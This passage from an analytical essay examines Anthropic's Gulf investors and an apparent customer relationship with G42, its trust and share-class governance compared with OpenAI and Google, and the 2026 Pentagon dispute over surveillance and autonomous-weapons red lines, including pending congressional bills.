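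OpenAI's supporters reasonably answer that the Emirates would also lose from a quarrel. The chips are American and Washington has to license their export, so a government that mistreated an American lab would put its own supply at risk. OpenAI also has far more computing power at home than in Abu Dhabi. Supporters add that if American companies stayed away, the Gulf would buy Chinese systems, and Washington would have no influence over any limits on using those for surveillance. The argument about mutual dependence is persuasive as long as the American government cares how the Emirates treat OpenAI's usage rules, but that government might not care about a dispute over Emirati dissidents.

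A data centre in the Gulf, unlike a shareholding, can also be physically attacked. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in response to the American and Israeli war against it. A lab that relies on computers in the Emirates therefore has a strong interest in the country's security and in good relations with the people who provide that security.

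### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic probably did not need Gulf money by late 2026. Mowshowitz noted that it still held $131 billion in October. Even if MGX had invested $25 billion, an implausibly high figure, Anthropic would have had more than $100 billion without it. The public offering and the private sale then brought in about $117 billion after fees.

However, Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due in the twelve months from the end of September. The cash on hand and the new proceeds would cover that about three and a half times, without counting revenue. The rest of its commitments, which total about $900 billion, are due over a much longer period. Anthropic may well have to raise money again, but it can choose its investors.

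Amodei was writing in July 2025, though, and could not have known any of this. Anthropic was then a much smaller company with better-funded competitors, and investors' enthusiasm could have faded. He also wrote that doing without the money would be "substantially harder", not that it would be impossible. Still, it is doubtful that even the September 2025 round depended on Qatar, because the $13 billion came from many other backers too, including Goldman Sachs and several venture capital firms.

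The justification became weaker with each round, and Anthropic kept accepting the money. MGX's purchase in the November offering is the hardest to justify by need, because other investors had ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling. A company and its bankers can normally influence who receives shares in an offering, so Anthropic could probably have turned MGX away. MGX could still have bought shares on the stock exchange, but its money would have gone to other shareholders instead of Anthropic.

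### Profit and prestige for Abu Dhabi

Anthropic could be accused of complicity in Emirati repression even if the Emirati state gained no influence over the company. The argument is that the state represses people, and that Anthropic knowingly makes it richer or more respectable without a good enough reason.

The State Department's human rights report on the Emirates for 2024, quoted by The Intercept, cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary arrest and the repression of people living in other countries. MGX is closer to this repression than most state funds are. In 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, placed Tahnoon at the centre of numerous hacking and surveillance operations. He also traced the messaging app ToTok to Tahnoon through G42. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Emirati government used ToTok to spy on people, and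 an engineer who worked at G42 at the time told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

The profit is also large. A $20 billion gain is about two-fifths of the $49 billion that investors committed to MGX's first fund. The gain exists only on paper until MGX sells, but there is now a public market for the shares it holds.

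If Anthropic had refused MGX's money, MGX would have invested it elsewhere, but hardly any other investment would have made so much so quickly. Anthropic therefore made Abu Dhabi richer than it would have been. The extra billions probably cause little extra repression, though, because a state with that much oil money can already buy all the spyware it wants.

Respectability may matter more. Selling a minority stake to a state investor need not contribute to the state's abuses, but it can help the investor look respectable. When MGX joined the May round, it announced that the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". A firm whose chairman oversees the Emirati security services could then present itself as a patron of AI safety, and Anthropic's reputation makes that claim more believable.

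A defender might reply that this standard would also condemn anyone who buys Emirati oil or flies with an Emirati airline, and perhaps it would, a little. Anthropic's case is worse because it believes its product could be used for repression and chose to sell part of the company to people with a record of using such tools. Need could excuse the sale, though that excuse was more convincing in 2025 than it is now.

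A customer relationship with G42 would be more serious than MGX's shareholding. The Intercept examined DNS data, the public records that connect website names to numerical addresses, and found that G42 and MGX had configured their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. Organisations usually add such records when they set up staff accounts, so the finding suggests that the two companies are customers, but it doesn't show what they use Claude for. Writing marketing copy would do little harm, but if G42 used Claude to read messages sent on an app like ToTok, Anthropic would be supplying the means of repression, which is much worse than paying a return to a repressive shareholder.

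Anthropic is in a better position to find out how a customer like G42 uses its models than it was with the Pentagon, whose prompts it could not see. It can monitor ordinary commercial accounts and close them, but it has not published anything about how it supervises such a customer.

The evidence about ToTok and hacking concerns Abu Dhabi, not Qatar. But Qatar is also a monarchy that allows no political parties, so the argument applies to QIA's money in a milder form.

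### Chinese customers and Emirati shareholders

In September 2025, the same month it announced Qatar's investment, Anthropic tightened its rules on Chinese customers. It barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic said such companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Amodei later said the policy had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

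Critics see a double standard in turning away Chinese firms while taking Emirati money. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi, like China, uses AI surveillance extensively. He concluded that Anthropic's arguments reflect "a cynical policy position" more than sincere dislike of authoritarian governments.

A Chinese parent company with 51 per cent of a firm can give it orders, while MGX, with 1 or 2 per cent of Anthropic, cannot. Anthropic could therefore answer that its rule is about control. But the rule governs who may use Claude, so the closer comparison is with G42 and MGX as customers. A Singapore logistics firm with a Chinese majority owner may not use Claude even to plan deliveries, but G42 apparently may use it, although its chairman runs national security for an authoritarian state and would hardly need a legal demand to obtain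 its data. If Anthropic is worried about intelligence services, G42 looks like at least as great a risk.

A better answer is that China is a different kind of threat. It is an adversary of the United States with a powerful military, and its labs copy American models to compete with them. The Emirates are an American security partner and depend on American chips. These are good national security reasons to treat the two countries differently, but they do not address the concern in Amodei's 2024 essay about human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The Emirates' good relations with Washington do not help a prisoner in Abu Dhabi.

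Amodei answers that one can support a rule for everyone without following it alone, and in many cases he is right. Someone who favours higher taxes need not pay extra while everyone else pays the old rate. The reasoning works when one person's restraint would require a large sacrifice and change little. It fits Gulf capital fairly well, since MGX was willing to fund OpenAI and xAI, and a refusal by Anthropic would have left Abu Dhabi with nearly as large a share of the industry.

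Anthropic doesn't always accept this reasoning. It refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause although competitors were willing to sign. The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's penalties threatened billions of dollars. More plausibly, Anthropic thinks it wrong to let its own model be used for mass surveillance, whatever other labs do, but doesn't think it wrong in the same way to take money from a government that carries out such surveillance. This position is coherent, and many people take a similar view of their own employers and customers, but it is considerably narrower than opposing authoritarian AI.

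Anthropic's warnings may be true despite this inconsistency, and Tokson himself generally agrees with the company about restricting chip exports to China. But the inconsistency makes the general warnings poor evidence of what Anthropic will refuse, especially in the Gulf, where its conditions for taking money became public only through a leak. Anthropic could publish those conditions: no board seat, no training cluster, and no special treatment for an investor that is also a customer. Outsiders would notice if it built a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but they would probably never learn if it treated G42's account leniently.

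## Whether company structure can hold a lab to its principles

If Anthropic's managers treated G42's account leniently or dropped a red line, outsiders might find out too late, so someone with authority inside the company would have to object. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors who hold that authority, and shareholders usually like large contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given part of that authority to a separate body meant to look after the public's interests, but Google has not.

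### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary company can turn down a profitable contract if they can plausibly argue that refusing will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Their legal position is weaker if they openly put another goal first. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the directors of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The directors argued that the measure would preserve the site's public-service culture, but the judge said that because they had chosen to run a for-profit company, they owed its shareholders the usual duties.

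Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it is "required to balance" these. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 post about its governance, says that Delaware law "expressly permits" the balancing. Both descriptions are fair, because the law requires directors to weigh all three but doesn't tell them how much weight to give each.

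Suppose an agency offers Anthropic $5 billion a year to turn purchased records into profiles of Americans, which Anthropic's red line forbids. The directors could refuse and cite the nurse in Ohio, whose interests they have to consider. They could also accept, arguing that the money would pay for safety research and that a less careful lab would otherwise do the work. Either decision would probably be proper under the Delaware statute, which accepts a decision if the directors are informed, have no personal stake in it, and have not chosen something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

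The nurse could not sue over the decision, because the statute gives no claim to the people a company affects. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2 per cent would have cost about $19 billion. Since the listing, about 22,500 shares have been enough, at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner gives for 20 November. MGX holds many times that number, and many early employees probably hold enough to qualify. But winning such a case would make the company give up $5 billion a year, so few investors have a financial reason to bring one.

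Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. Anthropic has promised to publish a report every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress towards five aims, one of which is that AI "strengthens democracy and global stability". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". An annual report would be a good place to announce any change to a red line, though Anthropic decides what goes into it.

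### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a single "Class T" share. Since February 2026, that share has let them elect and remove four of the seven directors.

The trustees are independent of management and investors and own no stock in Anthropic, so they lose no money when the company turns down a contract. The founders could lose a good deal, because each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those shares are worth about $21 billion at $88.91 a share, and each founder would still have more than $4 billion after giving away the 80 per cent that all seven have pledged.

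Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq would normally require an independent committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Advance notice lets management argue against a candidate it expects to be difficult, but not veto one.

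Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". When Anthropic filed its prospectus, those individuals were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth position was vacant.

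The board also had a vacancy, which mattered more. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director as of early October. The trustees had elected three, the common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors in preferred shares had elected one. The trustees had not filled their fourth seat since its holder resigned in May, so their directors made up only half the board. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

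The trustees cannot cancel a contract themselves. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, says the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the prospectus that gives the trustees no role in daily management or in setting strategy. Both accounts can be true, probably because trustees can stop a decision by persuading or replacing the directors they elect, though replacing directors would be a drastic response to one contract. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy", and gave tests for catastrophic risk as an example of what the trust should deal with. A trustee who had not read the details of a surveillance contract might mistake it for ordinary business.

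### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic issued the founders' special share, "Class F", when it listed. The share belongs to a company that the seven founders own, and it carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which decides the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The founders can outvote investors only while at least four of them agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. The trustees would then have by far the largest say in who runs Anthropic.

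The founders may also be able to overrule the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter, as amended in September, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. The agreement is now an exhibit to the prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

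The prospectus's cover page is consistent with that reading but doesn't settle it. It gives the trust authority over its four seats "generally", which implies exceptions. It also introduces "Class E" shares for employees other than the founders, which have no financial value and carry votes "only on certain limited matters". The cover does not state how large a majority the override needs. If the founders need the support of most of the staff, employees who joined because of the red lines could protect the trust, but if they need only a few, the trust depends on the founders' goodwill.

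### The same contract at three companies

Suppose the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each want to drop a rule against surveillance to win the $5 billion contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the change? | The trust's four directors, if they vote together, or the trustees, by replacing them | The OpenAI Foundation, by replacing the directors | The two founders, who control most of the votes |
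| Who must hear of it first? | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| Who can sue? | Holders of $2 million in shares | California's attorney general, perhaps; holders of 2 per cent while the company is private | Shareholders, if the company misled them |

Anthropic must tell its trustees in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. Changing a rule for customers doesn't resemble either example, so the trustees might learn of it only when everyone else does.

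OpenAI's foundation looks stronger on paper than Anthropic's trustees. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the foundation, a non-profit that owns 26 per cent of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director, whereas Anthropic's trustees control four of seven board seats. Axios considered Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation, but OpenAI now has both.

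Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to block the contract they might have to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept a few people partly separate. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, attends meetings of OpenAI's company board but cannot vote.

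Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. This power might not stop a surveillance contract, because the contract could use a model that OpenAI released months ago, and the committee might not regard lawful surveillance as a safety problem. The red line is also in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, so OpenAI cannot remove it alone, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to object.

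California's attorney general could try to enforce the memorandum if OpenAI stripped the foundation of its powers. He would have a weaker case if the foundation kept its powers and approved the contract.

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each, and no trust or foundation has authority over its board. The company has no public purpose for a shareholder to enforce, and a shareholder would have little basis for objecting that it had made $5 billion. DeepMind's founders might still have a claim under the agreement they signed when they sold their company. When Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, nobody outside the company had formal power to prevent it.

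### What employees can enforce

Engineers can influence which contracts a lab takes, even though no charter gives them a veto, because labs compete hard to hire them and lose years of knowledge when one resigns. After staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google let the contract lapse.

Later protests have achieved less. Google dropped its weapons pledge the year after DeepMind staff asked it to cut off military customers. OpenAI published stricter contract language within days of the 2026 open letter by OpenAI and Google employees, but customers were also deleting ChatGPT, so the letter may have had little to do with the change. Google signed with the Pentagon despite the letter. Engineers risk little by signing, and managers can reasonably guess that most signatories will stay. Turner's resignation from DeepMind was a stronger signal, but it involved only one employee.

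Engineers' influence over a lab also depends on where else they could work. If one lab dropped its red line while a competitor kept a similar one, the first lab's engineers could move to the competitor for much the same work and pay. Most of the large companies have now accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google's engineers can still threaten to leave for Anthropic, but Anthropic's engineers would have no obvious place to go if their employer accepted those terms too.

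The most powerful staff revolt so far overturned a board's decision. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI's staff put profit before safety. But the board had full legal authority and still could not make its decision stick when the workforce opposed it. Anthropic's trustees would have the same problem if they replaced directors over a contract that most employees wanted.

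Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a formal vote on some matters, but Rijo reports that holders lose the shares if they join a competitor, so an engineer who leaves for another lab in protest also gives up a vote that might have protected the trust. The listing is more useful because staff who can sell their shares can better afford to resign. Until they sell, though, the share price is a daily reminder of what a lost contract might cost them.

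Employees can act only on what they know. Few of them work on classified systems, and those who do cannot lawfully tell the rest about them.

### Whether the stock market weakens a red line

Anthropic's listing added many owners who had made no promises about how its systems would be used, but they have almost no say in the company. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and the prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A fund that wanted Anthropic to accept surveillance work could not elect even one director if the founders objected.

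Axios suggested that investors might value Anthropic less because of its public purpose, particularly after the Pentagon dispute. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. But Anthropic sold its shares easily while the Pentagon's exclusion of the company was in force, so any discount cannot have seriously impaired its ability to raise money.

Suppliers have a more direct way to press for sales. Rijo found that Google can make some of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. If Anthropic were about to miss a target, the $5 billion contract would bring in revenue and might also secure Google's funding. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure they create. Anthropic and Google made this arrangement privately, and it would exist without a listing.

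A listing also creates duties to disclose. If Anthropic told investors that it refuses mass surveillance while secretly selling it, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses. The risk of such lawsuits raises L, the harm from exposure in the condition for keeping a promise. But disclosure duties do not stop Anthropic from announcing that it has changed the rule.

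Disclosure duties are weakest for government work. A company generally has to report what a reasonable investor would consider important. The Pentagon's award was a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could probably have accepted the "any lawful use" clause without mentioning it in its accounts. Federal securities rules also keep classified information out of public filings, however large the contract.

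The risk of lawsuits may also make Anthropic's promises vaguer. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible in its prospectus and played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If its lawyers play down the red lines in the same way, shareholders will have fewer grounds to sue, but everyone else will find the promises harder to rely on.

The listing probably makes little difference to the red lines. The founders kept enough votes to ignore their new shareholders, and the new disclosure duties mostly don't apply to the contracts in question.

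### Investors and governments

These structures give a lab considerable protection from a government that invests in it, so buying shares would be a poor way for an authoritarian state to control Anthropic. MGX could buy ten times as many shares and still not win a board seat against the founders' wishes. KSL reports that some of this protection will remain after the founders' special share lapses, because directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers.

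A government can pressure a lab as a customer or regulator regardless of who owns the lab's shares. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic without owning any of it, and the penalty would have been the same if Anthropic had been an ordinary company. The legal form makes directors who refuse the government and lose billions safer from their own shareholders, but it does not reduce the loss. It also means that directors who agree to the government's terms cannot honestly claim that the law forced them to sign.

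Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is weak evidence that its structure works. The founders had no special share then, and the trustees gained the right to choose a majority of the board only that month. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conducted the talks and publicly refused. A different chief executive under the same charter might well have signed, and the trustees would have had three days to find out and replace enough directors to stop the deal.

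Concentrated control may even make it easier for a government to sway a lab. At Anthropic, officials need to persuade or frighten only a handful of founders and directors, some of whom the Federal Trade Commission could call to testify, whereas at a company with scattered owners they would have to worry about how thousands of shareholders might react to a deal. The trustees might help the founders resist. Two of the four work on national security, and that experience could help them recognise an improper demand, or it could make them quicker than most people to accept that the Pentagon needs what it asks for.

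OpenAI's structure allows California's attorney general, who answers to the state's voters and not to the president, to object if federal pressure leads the company to weaken its foundation. But a state official cannot release a company from a federal order. If the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to obey or persuade a court to block the order, regardless of who had elected its directors.

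## Whether a company's principles should hold against an elected government

Anthropic's managers were legally free to refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 and had promised to, but that does not settle whether they should have. A stronger duty can excuse a company from keeping a promise, and some people think companies have such a duty to let an elected government decide how to use force and gather intelligence.

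### The case for yielding

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to any company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash* reported that Hegseth later accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

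Some independent writers agree that the elected government should prevail. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what standard should govern the military's use of AI, if not the laws of an elected Congress. He points out that voters can replace the president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gruber (2026), another technology writer, reads Thompson's column as a case against "corporatocracy", or rule by companies.

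Restrictions that sound simple also need interpreting. Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asking what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. Luckey sells to the Pentagon, so he is not neutral, but the difficulty is real. Suppose a swarm of drones approaches an American base faster than any person could respond. If the contract forbids "fully autonomous weapons", somebody has to decide whether that covers software that shoots the drones down by itself. Anthropic's lawyers would then have a say in how the army defends its soldiers. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) compares this to Lockheed Martin selling the Pentagon an F-35 and then telling it which missions the jet could fly.

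In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, a student essay from Harvard Law School, Gantt (2026) agrees with the red lines but argues that they let the company's leaders make policy for almost 350 million Americans, who have no way to hold those leaders to account. Gantt adds that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI.

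An army also needs equipment it can count on. According to Fortune (2026), Michael was alarmed to realise how much the Pentagon depended on Claude, and worried that "some refusal" might put people at risk in the next fight. The Republic quotes him as wanting a "reliable, steady partner" as the military gives more autonomy to swarms of drones. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) say they think the supply-chain designation is unlawful, but accept that a supplier who can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. The appeals court in Washington later upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, partly because of similar worries.

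### The case for refusing

Amodei concedes much of this. In his statement of 26 February, he wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He claimed only that Anthropic should not have to supply Claude for two uses.

A company that declines to sell to the military does not thereby command it. The political scientist Amy Zegart worried that Anthropic's position gave one billionaire an extraordinary say in national defence. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replies that everyone who decides not to join a volunteer army also has some say in national defence, and nobody thinks they should have to win an election first. The analogy works well for a company that refuses to sell at all, but less well for Anthropic, which wanted to sell on conditions,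 because a recruit cannot normally enlist and then refuse to fight in certain wars.

Still, the conditions bound the Pentagon only because it had agreed to them, and it was free not to renew them. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor. He also says that the contract prevented Anthropic from suddenly cutting the military off from Claude. Written exclusions let an army plan ahead by buying something else for those tasks, which it cannot do when a supplier decides case by case.

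This makes a firm red line easier to defend than a flexible one. If Michael's account of the real-time exceptions is accurate, Anthropic's proposal came much closer to sharing in military decisions than a flat refusal would have.

It is also unclear whether the elected government had decided the matter. The "any lawful use" demand came from a memo by Hegseth, an appointed official, and Congress had never voted on it. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Hegseth on 27 February that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands" (Senator Markey's office's *Letter to DOD on AI Vendor Intimidation* (2026)). Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use AI however it wants. An election carries more authority than a poll, and the executive normally decides where Congress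 has set no limit. But the public had hardly chosen to let agencies use AI to analyze purchased records of people's movements.

Michael answered that the Pentagon would never conduct mass surveillance in violation of the Fourth Amendment because it is illegal. Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* objects that governments sometimes break the law. Repressive surveillance can also be lawful, which is the bigger problem. Even Thompson, who wants Anthropic to yield, writes that many supposed safeguards against surveillance were really just "friction", the effort surveillance used to take, which AI removes.

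The argument that companies should defer to elected governments is weakest when a project would make the government harder to remove. People defer to elected officials largely because they can vote them out. If an agency can identify everyone who attended a demonstration, fewer people will organise against the officials in charge. Deferring to the government on a tax rate or a troop deployment does not discourage opposition to the same degree.

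That reasoning supports Anthropic's refusal on surveillance better than its refusal on weapons, which Amodei justified mainly by citing unreliability. A manufacturer is well placed to know its product is unreliable and should say so, but armies routinely test risky equipment and decide to use it anyway. The argument that robots would obey orders soldiers might refuse is a better reason to hold out against elected officials.

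Anyone who defends Anthropic should be willing to apply the same rule to companies they dislike. Rozenshtein imagines a future administration whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most of Anthropic's supporters would want that administration to be able to drop xAI and buy elsewhere, so they would have little reason to object if the Pentagon did the same to Anthropic.

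### If someone else will do it, or nobody can

A company's refusal doesn't override an elected government that can buy the same service elsewhere, but it may not protect anybody either. The refusal does protect people when the government has no other supplier, but then one company is deciding what an elected government can do.

In February 2026 Anthropic looked nearly irreplaceable because Claude was the only model the military used for its most sensitive work. A defence official complained that the company was "that good" (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that this exclusivity gave the company leverage and also exposed it to pressure. But within hours of the ban, OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks, and by May seven other companies had done the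 same. Even if every big company had refused, the Pentagon would still have had the dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, that it had already deployed (Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, 2026). A week before the ban, Rozenshtein concluded that Anthropic's stance "can't actually constrain the government".

Suppose an agency wants to profile a million people a month and its supplier refuses to help. If the agency can switch to an equally good model the same day, the refusal protects nobody. If switching takes six months, the agency compiles six million fewer profiles. If it takes four years, the agency compiles 48 million fewer, but the company has blocked the policy for a president's entire term. The longer it takes to replace the company, the more people its refusal protects, but the greater the harm to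 democracy.

Thompson thinks a state will not tolerate a company it cannot replace. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company really owned something that powerful, it would have to accept a subordinate position or the government would destroy it. Wiblin replies that this may predict how governments behave, but it does not justify their behaviour. He adds that officials who feared companies with that much power would have acted against the whole industry, but the Pentagon punished one company and signed agreements with its competitors.

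Even a government with no other supplier has lawful options. Congress could require AI companies to provide the service, or the president could try to use the Defense Production Act, and the company would have to obey or go to court. Its refusal can therefore stop officials only when they act without such compulsion. This still gives the company more power than most suppliers have, but much less than it would need to overrule Congress.

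### What a refusal can achieve anyway

A refusal that only delays a programme can still be useful if Congress or the courts act in the meantime. Congress passes a defence bill most years, so a year's delay would usually give it one chance to allow or forbid the programme. Congress had not passed new limits when the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude ran out in early September 2026. A refusal may also leave the government with a worse model, which makes surveillance more expensive, though the model's errors could put more innocent people under suspicion.

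Anthropic's refusal attracted much public attention. Its two exclusions had been in its government terms since 2024 without leading to any major bill. In May and June 2026, a few months after the dispute became public, five senators introduced bills on military AI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The dispute was probably one cause among several, since the raid that captured Maduro and the war with Iran had also put military AI in the news. Schneier on Security dismisses Amodei's stance as "primarily posturing", because the publicity may have been worth more to Anthropic than the contract. Even if that was the motive, voters learned what the Pentagon was asking for, which was Gantt's concern.

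A company may also refuse because it does not want to take part in something wrong. An engineer who declines to build a system for scoring citizens' loyalty protects no one if a competitor builds it, but she is not responsible for building it. Wiblin argues that democracy requires the freedom to turn down work one opposes, and that undemocratic states force people to do such work. This is a good reason to let Anthropic refuse, but it does not protect the nurse in Ohio if the agency compiles her file with another company's model.

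She would be better protected if every lab insisted on the same strict terms. Altman offered to broker a truce between the Pentagon and the other labs on the night of the ban, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*. But OpenAI was willing to let the Pentagon define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons", so a truce on OpenAI's terms might have protected her very little. Strict terms across the industry would also leave the government with few other suppliers, and critics could then object that a handful of companies was overruling it.

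### Laws on weapons and on purchased data

A law avoids this dilemma because it applies to whichever company supplies the model, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Rozenshtein, Thompson and Gantt disagree about Anthropic, but all want Congress to act. Amodei does too. He said that a private company and the Pentagon arguing was not "the right long-term solution", but he also said that "Congress doesn't move fast" (Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy*).

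In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomes the ruling in Anthropic's favour but blames Congress for abdicating its duty to protect privacy by statute, which leaves Americans "reliant on the whims of private companies". EFF had argued earlier that companies must be allowed to set their own limits for as long as Congress fails to.

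| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill | Require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets; ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Committee finished its draft in June 2026 |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Prohibit certain military uses; require AI used in applying force to make no more errors than trained people | Introduced by June 2026 |
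| HALO Act (Schiff) | Set a clear chain of command for autonomous weapons; require tests with a realistic civilian presence | Introduced by June 2026 |
| Bipartisan Senate bill on frontier AI contractors | Create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance | Reported in October 2026 |
| House bill on data purchases | Stop agencies buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain | Passed the House in 2024; the Senate did not take it up |

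The defence bill is the most likely of these to become law, because Congress treats it as essential. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The text dated 8 December was still a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urges Congress to put robust limits in that version.

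The committee's rules would address part of Amodei's concern about weapons by requiring realistic testing and a way for operators to take back control. The rules would not ban fully autonomous weapons, and Arms Control Association reports that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon office that would oversee the tests could lose two-thirds of its budget under a proposed cut. Just Security finds that almost every Senate bill requires some human control, but that none fully defines it.

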